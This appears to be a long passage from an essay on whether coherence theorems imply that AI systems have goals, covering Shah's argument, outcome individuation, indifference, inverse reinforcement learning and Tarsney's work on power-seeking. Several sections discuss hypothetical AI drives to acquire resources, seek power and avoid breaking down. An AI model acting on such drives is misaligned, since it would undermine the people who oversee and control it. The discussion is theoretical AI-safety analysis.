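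In the general case, no trajectory of n steps can score more than n. An agent that follows the policy scores n with certainty, even if swaps sometimes fail, because U compares each action with the policy's choice after the history that actually occurred. Any policy with some chance of departing from this one has a lower expected score. These scores are utilities of trajectories, and ranking lotteries by expected utility always satisfies the four axioms. So every policy that picks a definite action after each history is coherent. The construction resembles Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's reward for following a policy, but it also covers policies that depend on the past.

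The proof assumes that the agent's actions do not affect how long it operates. Suppose keeping the first fruit would let the agent act ten times instead of three. If it deviated once and then followed the policy, it would score 9, whereas following the policy from the start would score 3. In the comments on Shah's post, another researcher therefore suggested that an agent should score nothing on every step after it deviates. Shah agreed, explaining that the original construction assumed an agent that never stops.

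As the last column of the table shows, the correction gives all four trajectories that begin with K a score of 0, so the utilities no longer favour what the policy would do after K. A better repair is to subtract 1 for every deviation from the policy instead of adding 1 for every match. The policy then scores 0 from any history onwards, and no other policy can do better, however long it keeps the agent running.

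Shah credits the construction to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which the researcher who suggested the correction co-wrote. The paper proposes training a reward model on people's feedback and using it to reward an agent during training. To show that a suitable reward function could exist, it considers the set H of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, a designer could reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. The same construction would work if H were defined by any other kind of behaviour. The paper also warns that a reward model may be unable to represent such a function, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

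The idea is older than either work. In 2011, the researcher Daniel Dewey wanted to find a pattern of behaviour common to all agents that maximise a utility function over their histories. Dewey concluded that there is none, because any agent maximises a function that assigns 1 to histories in which every action matches its own and 0 to all others.

### Three agents without goals

Shah describes three agents that fit the definition but do not seem to pursue anything: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy.

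For the twitching robot, U is 1 whenever it twitches. One reader objected that such a robot could still be dangerous, because it can't twitch after it breaks down and so might try to gain control of resources to keep itself running. That would be true of a machine trying to twitch as many times as possible. But Shah had in mind a random number generator wired to some motors, which does nothing to prevent a breakdown. If it breaks, an observer can still call it a maximiser by choosing a utility function that gives the highest value to breaking at that exact moment.

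The two descriptions fit the same behaviour as long as the robot can only twitch. They imply different behaviour if the robot could also repair itself by holding still for a minute. A machine that valued the number of twitches would hold still so that it could twitch more later, while Shah's robot would keep twitching until it fell apart.

The "A" agent's behaviour depends on what its actions are called. Suppose the two actions in the fruit market are named "ask" and "keep". The agent asks for a swap every time and spends all its money. If someone renames the actions "request" and "abstain", it never trades again, although nothing else has changed. An agent that wanted fruit or money would act the same under either set of names. But the "A" agent is a perfect maximiser in both markets if U(h, a) = 1 for actions that start with "A".

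The random policy is a fixed table of actions generated in advance, like the one from the seven coin tosses. A robot that tosses a new coin at each step is different, because it has no definite action that U could rank highest. A randomising policy can maximise expected utility only if the actions it chooses between have equal expected utility. Some utility function always makes them equal, so this robot is coherent too, but only by being indifferent between those actions.

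Shah argues that nobody can exploit these agents in any meaningful sense. A trader could take all of the "A" agent's money, but the agent has shown no sign of wanting to keep it. One could try to find out what it wants by asking what it would choose after thinking for a long time. But one could ask the same about a thermostat or a rock, and any rule that excludes them might also exclude some AI systems.

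Shah uses the example of a twitching robot to answer the objection that these agents are not intelligent and the argument about AI concerns only intelligent ones. The robot could contain an excellent model of the world that accurately predicts what each action would achieve but has no influence on its movements. Such a machine is possible and seems intelligent in at least one sense. Shah agrees that nobody would build it, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and does not follow from the axioms of decision theory.

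### What an observer would need to know

The four axioms still exclude some preferences over trajectories. Whether an observer can detect a violation depends on what kind of evidence is available.

| Evidence | What it contains in the three-step market | Can it reveal incoherence? |
|---|---|---|
| One observed trajectory | Three actions | No |
| The full policy | An action after each of seven histories | No |
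| Hypothetical choices | A preference between any two lotteries over the eight trajectories | Yes |

At the last level, the axioms exclude almost all possible preferences, even if we consider only choices between two guaranteed trajectories. Eight trajectories make 28 pairs, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to prefer one member of each pair. Only 40,320 of these, or about one in 6,700, are free of cycles. An agent whose hypothetical preferences were set by coin tosses would almost certainly be incoherent, whereas all 128 policies are coherent.

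The simplest violation involves three trajectories, X, Y and Z. Suppose an agent, if it could choose which trajectory would happen, would choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. No utility function can fit this cycle, just as none can fit the cycle in the money pump, so the agent is incoherent. An observer cannot detect this from a single run, because only one of the three trajectories can occur, and a utility function that assigns 1 to that trajectory and 0 to the others fits everything the observer saw.

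The full policy does not reveal it either. Imagine a host who rolls a die to decide which two of three fruits to offer, after which the agent eats the one it picks. From an apple and a banana it picks the banana, from a banana and a cherry it picks the cherry, and from a cherry and an apple it picks the apple. This looks like a cycle, but a trajectory includes the offer as well as the meal, so there are six possible trajectories:

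| Fruits on offer | Utility if the agent eats the first | Utility if the agent eats the second |
|---|---|---|
| apple, banana | 0 | 1 |
| banana, cherry | 0 | 1 |
| cherry, apple | 0 | 1 |

Each choice is the best one available. The agent never chooses between eating a banana after the first offer and eating a cherry after the second, because the die decides which offer it receives. To expose a cycle, the host would have to present the same complete trajectories in different pairs, which is impossible because each offer becomes part of the trajectory that follows.

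Independence is equally hard to test. The axiom applies to two gambles that share a possible prize, such as a cherry on tails. Hibbard points out that if outcomes are histories, the lotteries that follow two different actions never have an outcome in common. Getting a cherry after choosing the first gamble is a different history from getting a cherry after choosing the second, so no real choice has the form the axiom describes. Hibbard also notes that any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of histories can be represented by a utility function. Someone who then ranks lotteries by expected utility automatically satisfies continuity and independence.

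### What follows about goals

Shah's main argument is that any behaviour can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function, but some behaviour is not goal-directed. The fact that an AI can be described in this way therefore does not by itself show that it has goals.

The first premise is proved. The second relies on an intuitive idea of a goal, which Shah admits is fuzzy, but the three agents are clear enough cases to support it. Shah also defends the conclusion with a thought experiment about a universe without chance. A powerful AI that could predict everything in that universe would seem no less dangerous than one in ours. Yet the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences there, and it is hard to see how transitivity alone could make an AI a threat.

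The argument also affects the common worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. This slight error leads only to a sore toe. The worry makes more sense for a function that leaves out something important, such as whether people's experiences reflect reality. But such functions are a special group that already describes agents with goals. Omohundro's argument for the basic drives likewise starts with a system that has goals.

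AI may still have goals even if this argument is right. Shah argues against the claim that intelligence alone implies goals, but not against the separate claim that people are particularly likely to build machines with goals. Shah also expects that an AI with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. In later comments, Shah said goal-directed AI seemed more likely than before, because deep reinforcement learning had become a more plausible route to powerful systems.

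In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise what it did. Coherence arguments restrict combinations of outward behaviour and inner preferences. If an agent really wants to keep its money and also has cyclic preferences about fruit, it loses by its own standards, even if an outsider can invent a utility function that favours endless trading. Grace is right that the invented function need not be the agent's own. But anyone who uses this reply needs evidence about the agent's inner preferences, and knowing that the agent is intelligent does not provide it.

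The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a different objection, calling the claim that all behaviour can be rationalised "wildly misleading". Wentworth argued that coherence theorems start from some notion of resources and outcomes, and that they fit every system only when that notion is trivial, such as when outcomes are histories of the universe. A bacterium swimming for food has limited energy, so a theorem about the efficient use of resources yields predictions about it that could be false. Wentworth added that the argument from histories is weaker when one specifies everything a system would do in counterfactual situations, which people can often do in practice.

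Shah accepted that expected utility maximisation has content when the agent's counterfactual behaviour is known, or when there are resources the agent values only for what they can achieve. But the argument Shah was attacking is far more abstract. It assumes only that an AI is intelligent or coherent, which is not enough to work out what the AI would do in other circumstances. If counterfactual behaviour did imply goals in some sense, Shah would retitle the post to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk, and would leave the reasoning mostly unchanged.

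How much Wentworth's reply restores depends on which counterfactuals it refers to. Shah's construction fits every policy, and a full policy already describes what an agent would do in situations that never arise. With software, an experimenter can run a further test by restarting the same program many times and offering it a different pair of fruits each time. If its choices form a cycle, the experimenter can call it incoherent only by assuming that getting a banana is the same outcome whichever other fruit was offered. That assumption groups many trajectories together as one outcome.

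## When two outcomes count as the same

The state-based definition also depends on which states we group together. As Ngo points out, the trip around the Bay is incoherent under this definition only if we ignore that the returning traveller is older and has new memories. If such details count, each choice is between states that were never available before, so no series of choices can reveal a cycle.

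Adding a clock is enough to cause this. Suppose a state consists of a city and a date, and every taxi arrives. Whatever route the traveller takes, an observer can assign $200 to each city on the date the traveller was there, and nothing to any other city on that date. Skipping a visit loses $200 and saves at most two fares, or $100, so the actual route is the best one. If the state also records everything the agent has done, each state belongs to exactly one history, and the definition by states becomes the definition by trajectories. An observer can then give a state the value 1 whenever the agent's latest action was the one its policy prescribes, as in Shah's construction.

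In everyday life, people ignore most of these details. In Ngo's example, someone turns down an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Most of us would call this inconsistent, although accepting the second offer leads to a slightly different state, in which the customer has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. We treat that memory as irrelevant, like the exact timing of rustling leaves. No coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore such memories, and a rule to ignore all memories would be wrong, because what an agent learned while exploring can be very valuable.

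### Maurice's holidays

Philosophers call the question of what counts as one outcome individuation. John Broome's example, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), is a man named Maurice who chooses between two holidays at a time. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, works through the case. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. His preferences form a cycle, yet he has a sensible explanation for them. The usual defence is to split "home" into two outcomes:

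home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

This ranking is transitive, but the same method can remove any cycle. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B", at the top of the ranking, and "A when the alternative is C", at the bottom. Filipović applies this to an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb has no explanation like Maurice's and just hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Splitting Fiat in two makes his preferences transitive too.

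Redescribing outcomes can remove violations of independence as easily as violations of transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a common defence of the choices in Allais's problem, that winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had a guaranteed prize. In Yudkowsky's version, suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million 0.85 and $5 million 1, but that winning nothing after refusing a guaranteed $1 million has a utility of −1. The guaranteed $1 million (0.85) then beats a 90% chance of $5 million (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8), and a 45% chance of $5 million (0.45) beats a 50% chance of $1 million (0.425). *Decision Theory* warns that any violation of the axioms can be redescribed in a similar way, and that expected utility theory becomes "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality if outcomes include everything that matters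 to the agent.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory may not avoid the problem. In this version, the value of a coarse outcome is the average of the finer outcomes within it, weighted by their probabilities, so dividing an outcome more finely never changes its value. Suppose home without cowardice is worth 10 to Maurice, Rome 6, mountaineering 4 and home with cowardice 0. If staying at home has an even chance of being cowardly, "home" is worth 5. Maurice should then choose Rome over home and home over mountaineering, the opposite of what he does. But Mamou (2018) argues in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that Maurice can reply that "home" never described what he was choosing, because once he knows the alternative, he knows whether staying at home is cowardly.

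### Judging choices without knowing their purpose

The economist Amartya Sen drew a more general conclusion from cases like Maurice's. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused" and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

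In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a party takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple. If there had been a second apple, the guest would have taken an apple. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, that adding options should not reverse a preference between the options already there. The guest leaves the only apple because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. In another example, a woman accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she has just met. If he had also offered her marijuana, she would have turned down both and gone home.

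Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, explain why these cases differ. Politeness depends on what else is on the tray. The woman cares about what kind of man she is having coffee with, and the extra offer only gives her more information about him. An observer who knew nothing about manners or the woman's concerns could wrongly think either choice was irrational.

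Bhattacharyya and colleagues also show how to restore consistency. They write (x, A) ~ (x, B) when choosing x from menu A is the same, by the agent's own criteria, as choosing x from menu B. For the guest, taking an apple from a tray of two is the same as taking one from a tray of three, but different from taking the only one. The guest's choices are consistent when outcomes are grouped this way. But working out the grouping requires knowing about politeness, so they conclude that Sen's point still stands. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees that one has to look at motives but denies that this conflicts with the standard theory.

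Sen's point complicates the argument about AI, which infers goals from coherence. If Sen is right, an observer needs to know something about an AI's goals before judging whether it is coherent.

### Asking the agent

One way to learn which outcomes an agent distinguishes is to ask it. In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) hoped to show that decision theory could serve as a theory of practical rationality, but he recognised that distinguishing outcomes finely threatens to make the axioms trivial, because no behaviour could then reveal a cycle in an agent's preferences. Dreier would therefore ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering because he cares about what it would mean to turn it down and stay at home. If Maurice had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and did not care, his preferences would be irrational after all.

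Dreier also proposed a test in which Maurice imagines a choice that can never arise, between mountaineering and the version of staying at home where the alternative is Rome. Maurice's redescribed ranking puts that version of staying at home at the top, so he should prefer it to mountaineering. If he does not, his preferences are intransitive even under his own description of the outcomes.

Herb can pass the same test. He only has to prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, which fits his feelings well enough, so Filipović concludes that the test excludes too little. Mamou objects that it can also exclude too much. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home. She likes Rome even more, but it makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would fail a test designed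 for Maurice, because she always prefers the mountains to home. For her, the questioner should instead have split Rome into two outcomes, depending on whether she could have stayed at home. To find out in general which outcome to split, someone would have to go through all the imaginary choices of this kind.

An AI's answer is also another piece of behaviour. A questioner would need evidence that the answer reflects what drives the AI's choices before relying on it.

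### Differences that should not matter

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, whatever the agent says. Equivalently, the agent may draw as many distinctions as it likes, but must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in this way. For Broome, a difference matters if it makes an outcome better or worse. Maurice may treat "home" as two outcomes if cowardice makes staying there worse, but Herb may not do the same with Fiat if having Volkswagen on the list doesn't affect how good the investment is.

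Broome's rule gives transitivity some content again, but only by forbidding certain preferences outright. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself and that reason can object only to inconsistent combinations. Unlike the four axioms, Broome's rule conflicts with that view.

Deciding which differences should count is also hard. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to them. If feeling silly justifies splitting "home", then Herb's hatred of certain pairings seems to justify splitting "Fiat" too. If it does not justify the split, Maurice may reasonably ask what he gains by ignoring something that bothers him. Filipović thinks every such remedy faces this problem. Limits based on the agent's own concerns allow almost anything, and limits imposed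 from outside need a further theory of what is worth caring about.

Mamou would leave the question of when two outcomes count as the same to a separate theory of how to describe decisions. Decision theory applies its axioms to a description that is assumed to include everything the agent cares about. Mamou illustrates this with a well-known experiment in which people choose between two programmes against a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most prefer to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, most reject the certain loss of 400 people and take the gamble. To call these people inconsistent, we have to assume that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome, which seems obvious but does not follow from any axiom.

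A money pump cannot settle whether two outcomes count as the same either. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home. A trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now mean turning them down, which Maurice thinks is cowardly, so he pays to go. He has lost money, even though his preferences are transitive if staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a separate outcome. Broome compares the trader to someone who steals Maurice's shirt and sells it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader used no knowledge that Maurice lacked. The pump works because the trader treats a holiday as the same good whatever Maurice turned down to get it, so it presupposes a coarse description of outcomes. Filipović would accept that description and give up transitivity as a universal requirement,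 which would remove one of the premises of the argument about AI.

### Outcomes that no optimiser would tell apart

The main repair proposed for the AI argument uses facts about the world to decide which trajectories to group together. In reply to Ngo, the researcher Wei Dai suggested treating two trajectories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. An optimisation process is anything that selects some results over others, such as evolution, a training algorithm or a team of programmers. A utility function has to give every trajectory in a group the same number.

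Suppose Shah's twitching robot moves left or right at each of three steps, following a random list that reads left, right, left. If each of the eight possible sequences is a separate outcome, Shah's construction gives the robot's own sequence a higher utility than any other. But probably no agent in our world cares which sequence occurs. If we therefore count all eight as one outcome, no utility function can favour the robot's sequence over the rest. An observer could then call the robot a maximiser only by saying that it is indifferent between all eight.

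Wei Dai's grouping also reveals the cycle in the fruit game, where a die decides which two fruits a host offers. The agent's choices fitted a utility function only because each combination of offer and meal counted as a separate outcome. If no optimiser cares which fruit the agent turned down, only three outcomes remain, one for each fruit, and the choices form a cycle that no utility function fits. A utility function can still fit the choices of Sen's polite guest, because people do care who takes the last apple and the grouping therefore keeps those outcomes separate.

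The proposal also allows the goals that values for single states cannot express. People care about promises and complete performances, so trajectories in which an agent keeps a promise still count as different from those in which it breaks one. But people also care about travel. Tourists pay for round trips and companies compete to sell them, so some optimisers distinguish a tour of the Bay from staying in San Francisco. An agent can therefore prefer the tour, and the proposal counts the standard example of incoherence as coherent.

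One could count only the distinctions that matter to the process that produced the agent. If the agent's programmers care only about where it is and how much money it has, the circular trip is a waste by their standards, but the agent may not share those standards.

It is also unclear whether the agent itself should count as an optimiser. If it does, a machine that wanted to twitch left, right, left would make that sequence a separate outcome, so we would have to know what the machine wanted before we could list the outcomes. If the agent does not count, an AI could perfectly pursue an interest that nobody else shares and still be classed as incoherent.

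Shah replied that this kind of repair makes the argument depend on empirical facts about the people or processes that build agents, and doubted that coherence then adds much to the argument. Wei Dai maintained that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" is a meaningful prediction when read this way, but was unsure what larger conclusion it was supposed to support.

Both points seem right. Relying on empirical facts doesn't make a prediction worse. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem holds for any way of dividing trajectories into outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer Wei Dai's. Ngo reached a similar conclusion about states. For the definition to be substantial, it would have to classify states by the features that humans consider important, and no theorem identifies those features.

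Some philosophers accept that the theory excludes nothing and use it to organise a description of what an agent wants and believes. This approach may help describe an AI whose goals are already known, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to have any particular goals.

The argument about AI therefore faces a dilemma. If outcomes are described in enough detail, every agent is coherent, and if they are described in less detail, someone has to decide which differences matter. Suppose an AI assistant moves a meeting from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then back to Monday. If the outcome includes every email the changes produced, the assistant may have preferred each new situation to the one before. If the outcome is only the day of the meeting, the assistant has ended up where it started, but anyone who calls that incoherent has already decided that the emails do not matter.

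## Indifference and the breaking of ties

Even if everyone agrees on how to group outcomes and the agent returns to the same states, the definition by states still needs a rule for what a coherent agent does when two options are equally good. The natural rule is that the agent may take either, since it loses nothing by doing so. Ngo noticed that every sequence of actions is then coherent, because the agent may be indifferent between all outcomes.

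If the value v(s) of every state in the Bellman equation is 0, then U(s) = 0 solves the equation, every action has an expected utility of 0, and all actions tie for best. These preferences also satisfy the four axioms. They are complete and transitive because they rank every pair of lotteries as equal. Continuity and independence apply only when an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, which an indifferent agent never does, so it satisfies both trivially.

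Shah's construction needs a different utility function for each policy. A constant utility function fits every policy and requires no record of the past. For example, a traveller who cares about neither money nor cities can circle the Bay forever and still maximize utility.

### Ten turns at a junction

An agent comes to the same junction ten times, turning left six times and right four times. Each turn leads into a lane back to the junction, and the two lanes take equally long. L and R are the values of being in the left and right lanes.

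| Values | Mistaken turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| L greater than R | The four right turns | 4(L − R) |
| R greater than L | The six left turns | 6(R − L) |
| L equal to R | None | 0 |

The agent's record fits only if it values left and right equally. The agent is therefore coherent if the definition lets it break ties however it likes, but incoherent if each action must be strictly better than the alternative, because then no values fit. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten turns, the permissive rule allows all and the strict rule allows two, ten lefts or ten rights.

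Requiring every choice to be strictly better than its alternatives excludes too much. If a room has two doors into the same corridor, no assignment of values to states can make one door better than the other, so an agent that leaves the room counts as incoherent whichever door it uses. A workable definition has to allow some ties without allowing an agent to be indifferent to everything.

### Zero rewards and satisfied shoppers

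Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

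(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

Here R lists the reward for each state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and V lists the expected total discounted reward from each state under the policy. P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. In every state, the policy must lead to a future at least as good as the one that follows action a. If all rewards equal the same number c, including zero, every entry of V is c/(1 − γ), so all actions lead to equally good futures and the condition holds for any policy.

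Amin and Singh tried to narrow down the possible rewards by watching one agent in several environments. An experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few to recover the agent's rewards, up to the choice of zero and unit. But a constant reward still fits the agent's behaviour after any number of experiments. No procedure can reliably recognise an indifferent agent, because such an agent may behave exactly like one that wants something. Amin and Singh therefore judge a procedure only by how well it does on agents whose rewards are not constant.

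*Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes uninformative solutions of this kind as a weakness that inverse reinforcement learning shares with other methods for inferring objectives from decisions. Researchers usually respond by adding a criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell did this, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers rewards from several demonstrators, and warns that a solver may still return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. One of the paper's remedies is to pick the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy, such as acting at random. This works if the demonstrators achieve something that the baseline does not, which the researchers have to know or assume.

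Economists have a similar problem with shoppers. Suppose apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and a shopper spends $4 on two apples. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $4 on two bananas. The same money would have bought two bananas and an apple in the first week, and two apples and a banana in the second. If the shopper always wants more fruit, the first purchase implies that two apples are better than two bananas, and the second implies the opposite. If the shopper doesn't care about fruit, the purchases don't imply either preference.

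The economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that covers the general case, and Hal Varian later developed it into a standard test. A shopper's purchases fit a utility function that increases with the quantity of goods exactly when the purchases contain no contradiction of this kind. Some condition on the utility function is needed, because a constant function fits any purchases. A weaker condition called non-satiation is enough, which requires that whatever bundle the shopper has, some slightly different bundle would be better.

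Non-satiation is a reasonable assumption about people who could spend their money on something else, but it is more awkward in the argument about AI. Omohundro wanted to show that AI systems will try to acquire resources, and a test of coherence that assumes an AI always wants more money or energy already assumes much of that conclusion.

### Paying to show a preference

Another approach is to infer a strict preference only when the agent gives something up for it. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested such a test in 1954, and Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, made it exact. If a cent is placed in one of the two lanes, an agent that is indifferent between the lanes and wants money should choose the lane with the cent every time. But an agent that strictly prefers the left lane will still choose it if the bonus in the right lane is small enough.

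An agent that kept turning left six times in ten, wherever the cent was, would fail the test if it wanted the cent. If it was also indifferent to money, the same behaviour would be coherent.

Danan gives an example in which a shopper always picks the bundle with the larger total quantity of two goods, and breaks ties by picking the one with more of the first good. At least three sets of tastes fit these choices:

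- The shopper cares about the total first and the first good second.
- The shopper cares only about the total, and uses the first good to choose between bundles that are equally good.
- The shopper cares about nothing and has simply fallen into this habit.

Danan proves that only one set of tastes can fit if tastes are continuous and never satiated, and if the shopper always chooses a strictly preferred option. In this example, the second set fits. The first is not continuous, because the shopper would prefer three apples and two bananas to two apples and three bananas, but adding even the smallest slice of fruit to the other bundle would reverse that preference. The third, universal indifference, violates non-satiation, so the test excludes it only because Danan assumes that the shopper always wants something better. Danan also assumes complete preferences, because a small bonus would decide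 the choice for an agent that ranks two options equal, but might not for one that cannot rank them.

### Limits on indifference

Ngo doubted that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent about the effects of most of its actions, and considered excluding preferences that involve indifference too often. But Ngo admitted that this would make the definition subjective, because someone would have to decide how often is too often.

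A definition that limits how often an agent can be indifferent must also specify whether to count places or choices. Suppose a town has 20 junctions and the agent is indifferent at only one of them, but makes half of its turns there. It is indifferent at 5% of junctions and on 50% of turns, so it meets a 10% limit if we count junctions but not if we count turns.

A low limit would also exclude agents with clear goals. Omohundro's chess program, whose only goal is to win, is indifferent between all moves that guarantee a win. An agent that cares only about something it cannot affect is indifferent between all its actions.

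A reader replied to Ngo that there is a less subjective way to rule out ties. If rewards come from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exact tie is zero. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a result of this kind for MDPs. At the junction, L and R can be pictured as the coordinates of a random point in a square. The lanes tie only if the point lies exactly on the diagonal, which has no area.

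The same reasoning works with more states. The expected total reward of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state, where the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy visits them. Two policies with different weights tie only if the rewards lie on a flat slice, with no volume, through the space of possible rewards. A finite environment has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so the slices together also have no volume. The two doors into the same corridor are an exception, because they lead to the same visits and so tie under any rewards.

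This gives the definition by states some content. If L and R come from a continuous distribution, a coherent agent will almost certainly turn left all ten times or right all ten times, so a mixed record is strong evidence of incoherence.

However, the result depends on the distribution. If L and R are independent and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, they tie one time in ten. If one place in a town of 20, chosen uniformly at random, is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the two lanes tie 90% of the time. Designers often use rewards like this, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for anything else. Turner and colleagues also consider distributions that always reward one particular state. At a fork in one of their examples, turning left is always optimal under one such distribution and never optimal under another. The axioms give no reason to choose one distribution over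 another.

Near ties are also possible under a continuous distribution. If L and R are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they differ by less than 0.01 about 2% of the time. An agent that can't measure such small differences might sometimes turn one way and sometimes the other, and lose almost nothing by doing so.

Excluding ties does not fix the definition by trajectories either. In the three-step fruit market, Shah's function gave the policy's own trajectory 3 points and every other trajectory at most 2. The policy's trajectory would still rank first if each score changed by less than half a point. The set of utility functions that favour it therefore has positive volume, and a continuous distribution can give that set a positive probability.

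### Rules for breaking ties

A definition could instead include a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. But an agent indifferent to everything would then behave much like Shah's "A" agent, and renaming the actions would change what counts as coherent. If each agent could have its own rule, the rule could prescribe a different action in every state, and any policy would be coherent again.

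An agent can also break ties at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) studies a "random agent", an expected utility maximiser that has a randomly generated utility function and is equally likely to choose any of the options that tie for best. If such an agent were indifferent between the lanes, the probability that it would turn left exactly six times in ten would be 210/1,024, or about 21%, and the probability that it would turn left all ten times would be only 1/1,024. A longer record could count against coherence, because an agent that turned left 600 times in 1,000 would almost certainly not be breaking ties with a fair coin, and could not have a strict preference for either lane.

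As Danan points out, the assumption that an indifferent agent must randomise is hard to justify. Such an agent loses nothing by always turning left, or by turning left with 60% probability, and a trader could not exploit either habit.

The choice of rule can also change what a theory predicts. Suppose an agent will eat one fruit and must first choose between a room with an apple and a banana and a room with an apple, a banana and a cherry. Its utility function is random, with no bias towards any fruit and no ties between them. With probability 1/3 it likes the cherry best and chooses the larger room. Otherwise both rooms contain its favourite, so it tosses a coin. It chooses the larger room with a probability of

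1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

This is an example of Tarsney's result that a random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that strictly expands the set of lotteries available to it. If the agent always broke ties in favour of the smaller room, it would choose the larger one only 1/3 of the time.

Tarsney separately gives probability zero to utility functions that rate every outcome the same, because a system with no final goals does not seem to be a genuine agent. This is reasonable when predicting what agents with goals will do, but an argument that coherence implies goals cannot exclude agents without goals from the start.

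Some methods build randomness into the objective. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) adds a term that depends on the policy, which prevents constant rewards from explaining arbitrary behaviour. In a common version, this term rewards unpredictability, so if the lanes are equally good, the best policy is to turn left exactly half the time. If the junction agent's policy is to turn left 60% of the time, it now has a slight preference for the left lane instead of none. With a weight of 1 on unpredictability, L must exceed R by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But this changes what coherence means, because the ideal agent deliberately takes the worse lane 40% of the time.

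### Everything as an agent

The difficulty also affects the definition of agency in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which asks when we can treat a group of agents as a single agent. In the paper's models, each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines how it behaves. A mechanism counts as an agent with a given utility function if, whatever the other mechanisms are, no alternative would give it a higher expected utility. Under a constant utility function no alternative is ever better, so every mechanism counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a description makes no false predictions but also no informative ones.

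They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose behaviour changes in response to at least one change in the other mechanisms. This lets them prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members each follow a fixed rule regardless of the others cannot form a non-trivial agent. But the extra condition concerns only behaviour and does not exclude constant utility. A mechanism that responded to each change in the others according to a table of coin tosses would almost certainly count as non-trivial.

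## Coherence relative to an agent's beliefs

Real agents often lack the information that an agent in an MDP has. Suppose again that the fruit trader hands over closed boxes whose labels are right 80% of the time. An agent that likes bananas best and cherries least pays a cent to swap its apple for the box marked "banana", and finds a cherry inside. It is worse off, but it made a sensible choice given what it knew.

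Ngo's definition for agents with imperfect information therefore moves from MDPs to POMDPs, and requires only that the agent do what is best according to its own beliefs. The agent starts with a prior w, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about how the world is arranged and how it responds to actions. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives hypothesis ν the probability

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / Σ w(μ) × μ(h).

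Here ν(h) is the probability ν assigns to the agent's observations given the actions it took, and the sum runs over all hypotheses μ. Behaviour is coherent if there is some prior and some utility function for which every action the agent took had the highest expected utility. The expectation uses the updated probabilities and assumes the agent's later actions will also maximise expected utility.

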